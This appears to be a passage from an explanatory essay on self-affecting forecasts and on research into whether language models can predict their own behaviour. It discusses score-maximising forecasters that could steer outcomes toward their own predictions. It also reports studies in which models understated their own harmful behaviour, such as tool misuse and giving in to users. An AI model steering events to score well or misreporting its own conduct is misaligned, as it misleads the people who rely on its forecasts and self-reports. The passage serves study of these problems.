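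Their training requirement is meant to prevent this by treating equally likely futures alike, so that any pull towards 10 needs a matching pull towards −10. They acknowledge that a pull towards 0, which is its own mirror image, would still meet the requirement. The proposal is also mainly theoretical so far. It sets requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't give a complete algorithm, and its safety theorem assumes that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous systems among those with similar accuracy.

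### What it means for a program to have answered otherwise

All these calculations compare the forecast someone published with others they might have published. Boeken and colleagues write the response function with do(F), which means that something outside the system sets the forecast to F and leaves everything else unchanged. The comparison is harmless for a newspaper poll. A newspaper could print 55 per cent in one edition and 50 in another, and readers would respond to the number on the page, even though the pollster's method, applied to that week's interviews, could only have produced 55.

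The comparison is harder to interpret for a deterministic program reasoning about itself. If its code and data lead it to announce 60, the statement "this program announces 70 on these data" is false in the same way as a false statement of arithmetic. In ordinary logic, an "if–then" statement with a false first half is true whether or not its second half is true. "If this program announces 70, its loss will be 0" and "If this program announces 70, its loss will be 1" are therefore both true. If the program could prove in advance that it won't announce 70, it could prove both statements, and neither would help it decide what to announce.

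A forecasting program can treat its answer as a number supplied from outside. It can then work out what readers would do on seeing 70 without supposing that its own code produced 70. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that answered 60 could have answered 70 to the same question.

### When other people can run the forecaster

Supplying the number from outside is less satisfactory if people respond to the program as well as to its published answer. Take the event with probability 0.2 + 0.7p again, but suppose that only firms that own copies of the forecasting program influence it. Like Scriven's avoider, these firms repeat the calculation instead of waiting for the announcement. They run their copies the night before and act on the result, without reading the published forecast.

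"What if the program had announced 100 per cent?" now has two meanings, and they favour different forecasts.

| What is different | What the firms' copies show | Best-scoring forecast | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the published number | The program's usual answer | 67% | 67% |
| The program's answer wherever it runs | The same as the published number | 100% | 90% |

If only the published number changes, the change has no effect on the event. The forecaster's best report is then the actual chance of the event given what the copies show. Since the copies show the same answer as the original, only a report of 67 per cent matches that chance. If the program's answer changes everywhere, the firms respond to the change, and the earlier calculation favouring 100 per cent applies.

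The same forecasts are accurate under both meanings, because an actual forecast of 67 per cent is correct under either. But the forecast that a score-maximising program should give depends on which meaning is used. Oesterheld and colleagues point to a related dispute in philosophy between causal and evidential theories of what to believe when beliefs affect the facts. The first meaning seems right for someone who can alter only the printed number, while the second is right for a developer deciding which program to release, because every copy will share the chosen design.

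The distinction also affects the remedies. Hudson's argument for competition treats the rival's forecast as fixed while a forecaster considers changing its own. If the rivals are copies of one program with the same data, a change to the program changes both forecasts. Each then always scores zero against the other, so the program gains nothing by either steering the outcome or forecasting honestly. Hudson's experiments avoided this by holding the copy's forecast fixed during each training step. Bengio and colleagues define a change of answer as an intervention on one question that doesn't change the system's answers to any others. That gives "otherwise" a clear meaning, but a firm could still learn much the same thing the day before by asking a slightly reworded question.

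### How well language models predict themselves

A forecaster may also need to predict its own later answers. An AI system that forecasts next year's house prices, for example, should allow for the forecasts it will publish in the meantime. Researchers have begun to test language models on simpler versions of this task.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to answer hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the others did, which they took as evidence that it had access to information about itself that its recorded behaviour didn't provide.

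*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, some models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well without special training. But when two rules applied equally well to a situation, every model in those tests was only marginally better than chance at predicting which one it would use. The paper suggests that a model predicts itself better than others do because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, not because the model observes its own processing.

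*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models in Binder's experiment differed a great deal from one another, so a model might predict itself best simply because the others were unlike it. In the paper's own experiments, a model's statements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched the probabilities that the model itself assigned to sentences no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

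Newer work tests behaviour that matters more to users. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations of model behaviour, such as whether a model misuses a tool or gives in when a user disagrees. They measured how often each model behaved in these ways under various conditions and asked it to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line with each other, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

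| What the model had to predict | Correlation with its actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own behaviour, from a general description | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |

Asking the model about itself was therefore no more informative than asking it about AI systems in general. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The most advanced models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge, and models understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged self-knowledge as mixed. That seems fair, although the positive results mostly concern small features of short answers.

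Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow self-predictions but changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict. Popper's machine had the same problem, because storing a measurement of its own state changed that state. Ordinary training doesn't search for a record that would stay correct after the model learned it.

### Why these results don't conflict with Popper or Turing

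Popper's argument rules out a general method for predicting all of a machine's own later states, but the successful experiments require far less. To predict the second character of its reply, a model can do much of the work of composing the reply and then report only that character. It doesn't have to list every internal state of the later run, or predict the result of a calculation already under way before it finishes. Turing's proof rules out a method that is right about every program, but not a model that is often right about itself.

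The experimenters also don't show the model the prediction during the run being predicted. If they showed it the predicted second character and told it to use a different one, a model that followed the instruction would make every prediction wrong, as the box with two lights does.

The poor results don't support Popper either. Anyone with a copy of a model can measure how often it gives in to users by running it on the test items, as Blandfort and Pawar did. The models predicted this behaviour poorly even though it was easy to measure. The low correlations therefore reflect how developers have built and trained these models so far, and don't follow from any theorem.
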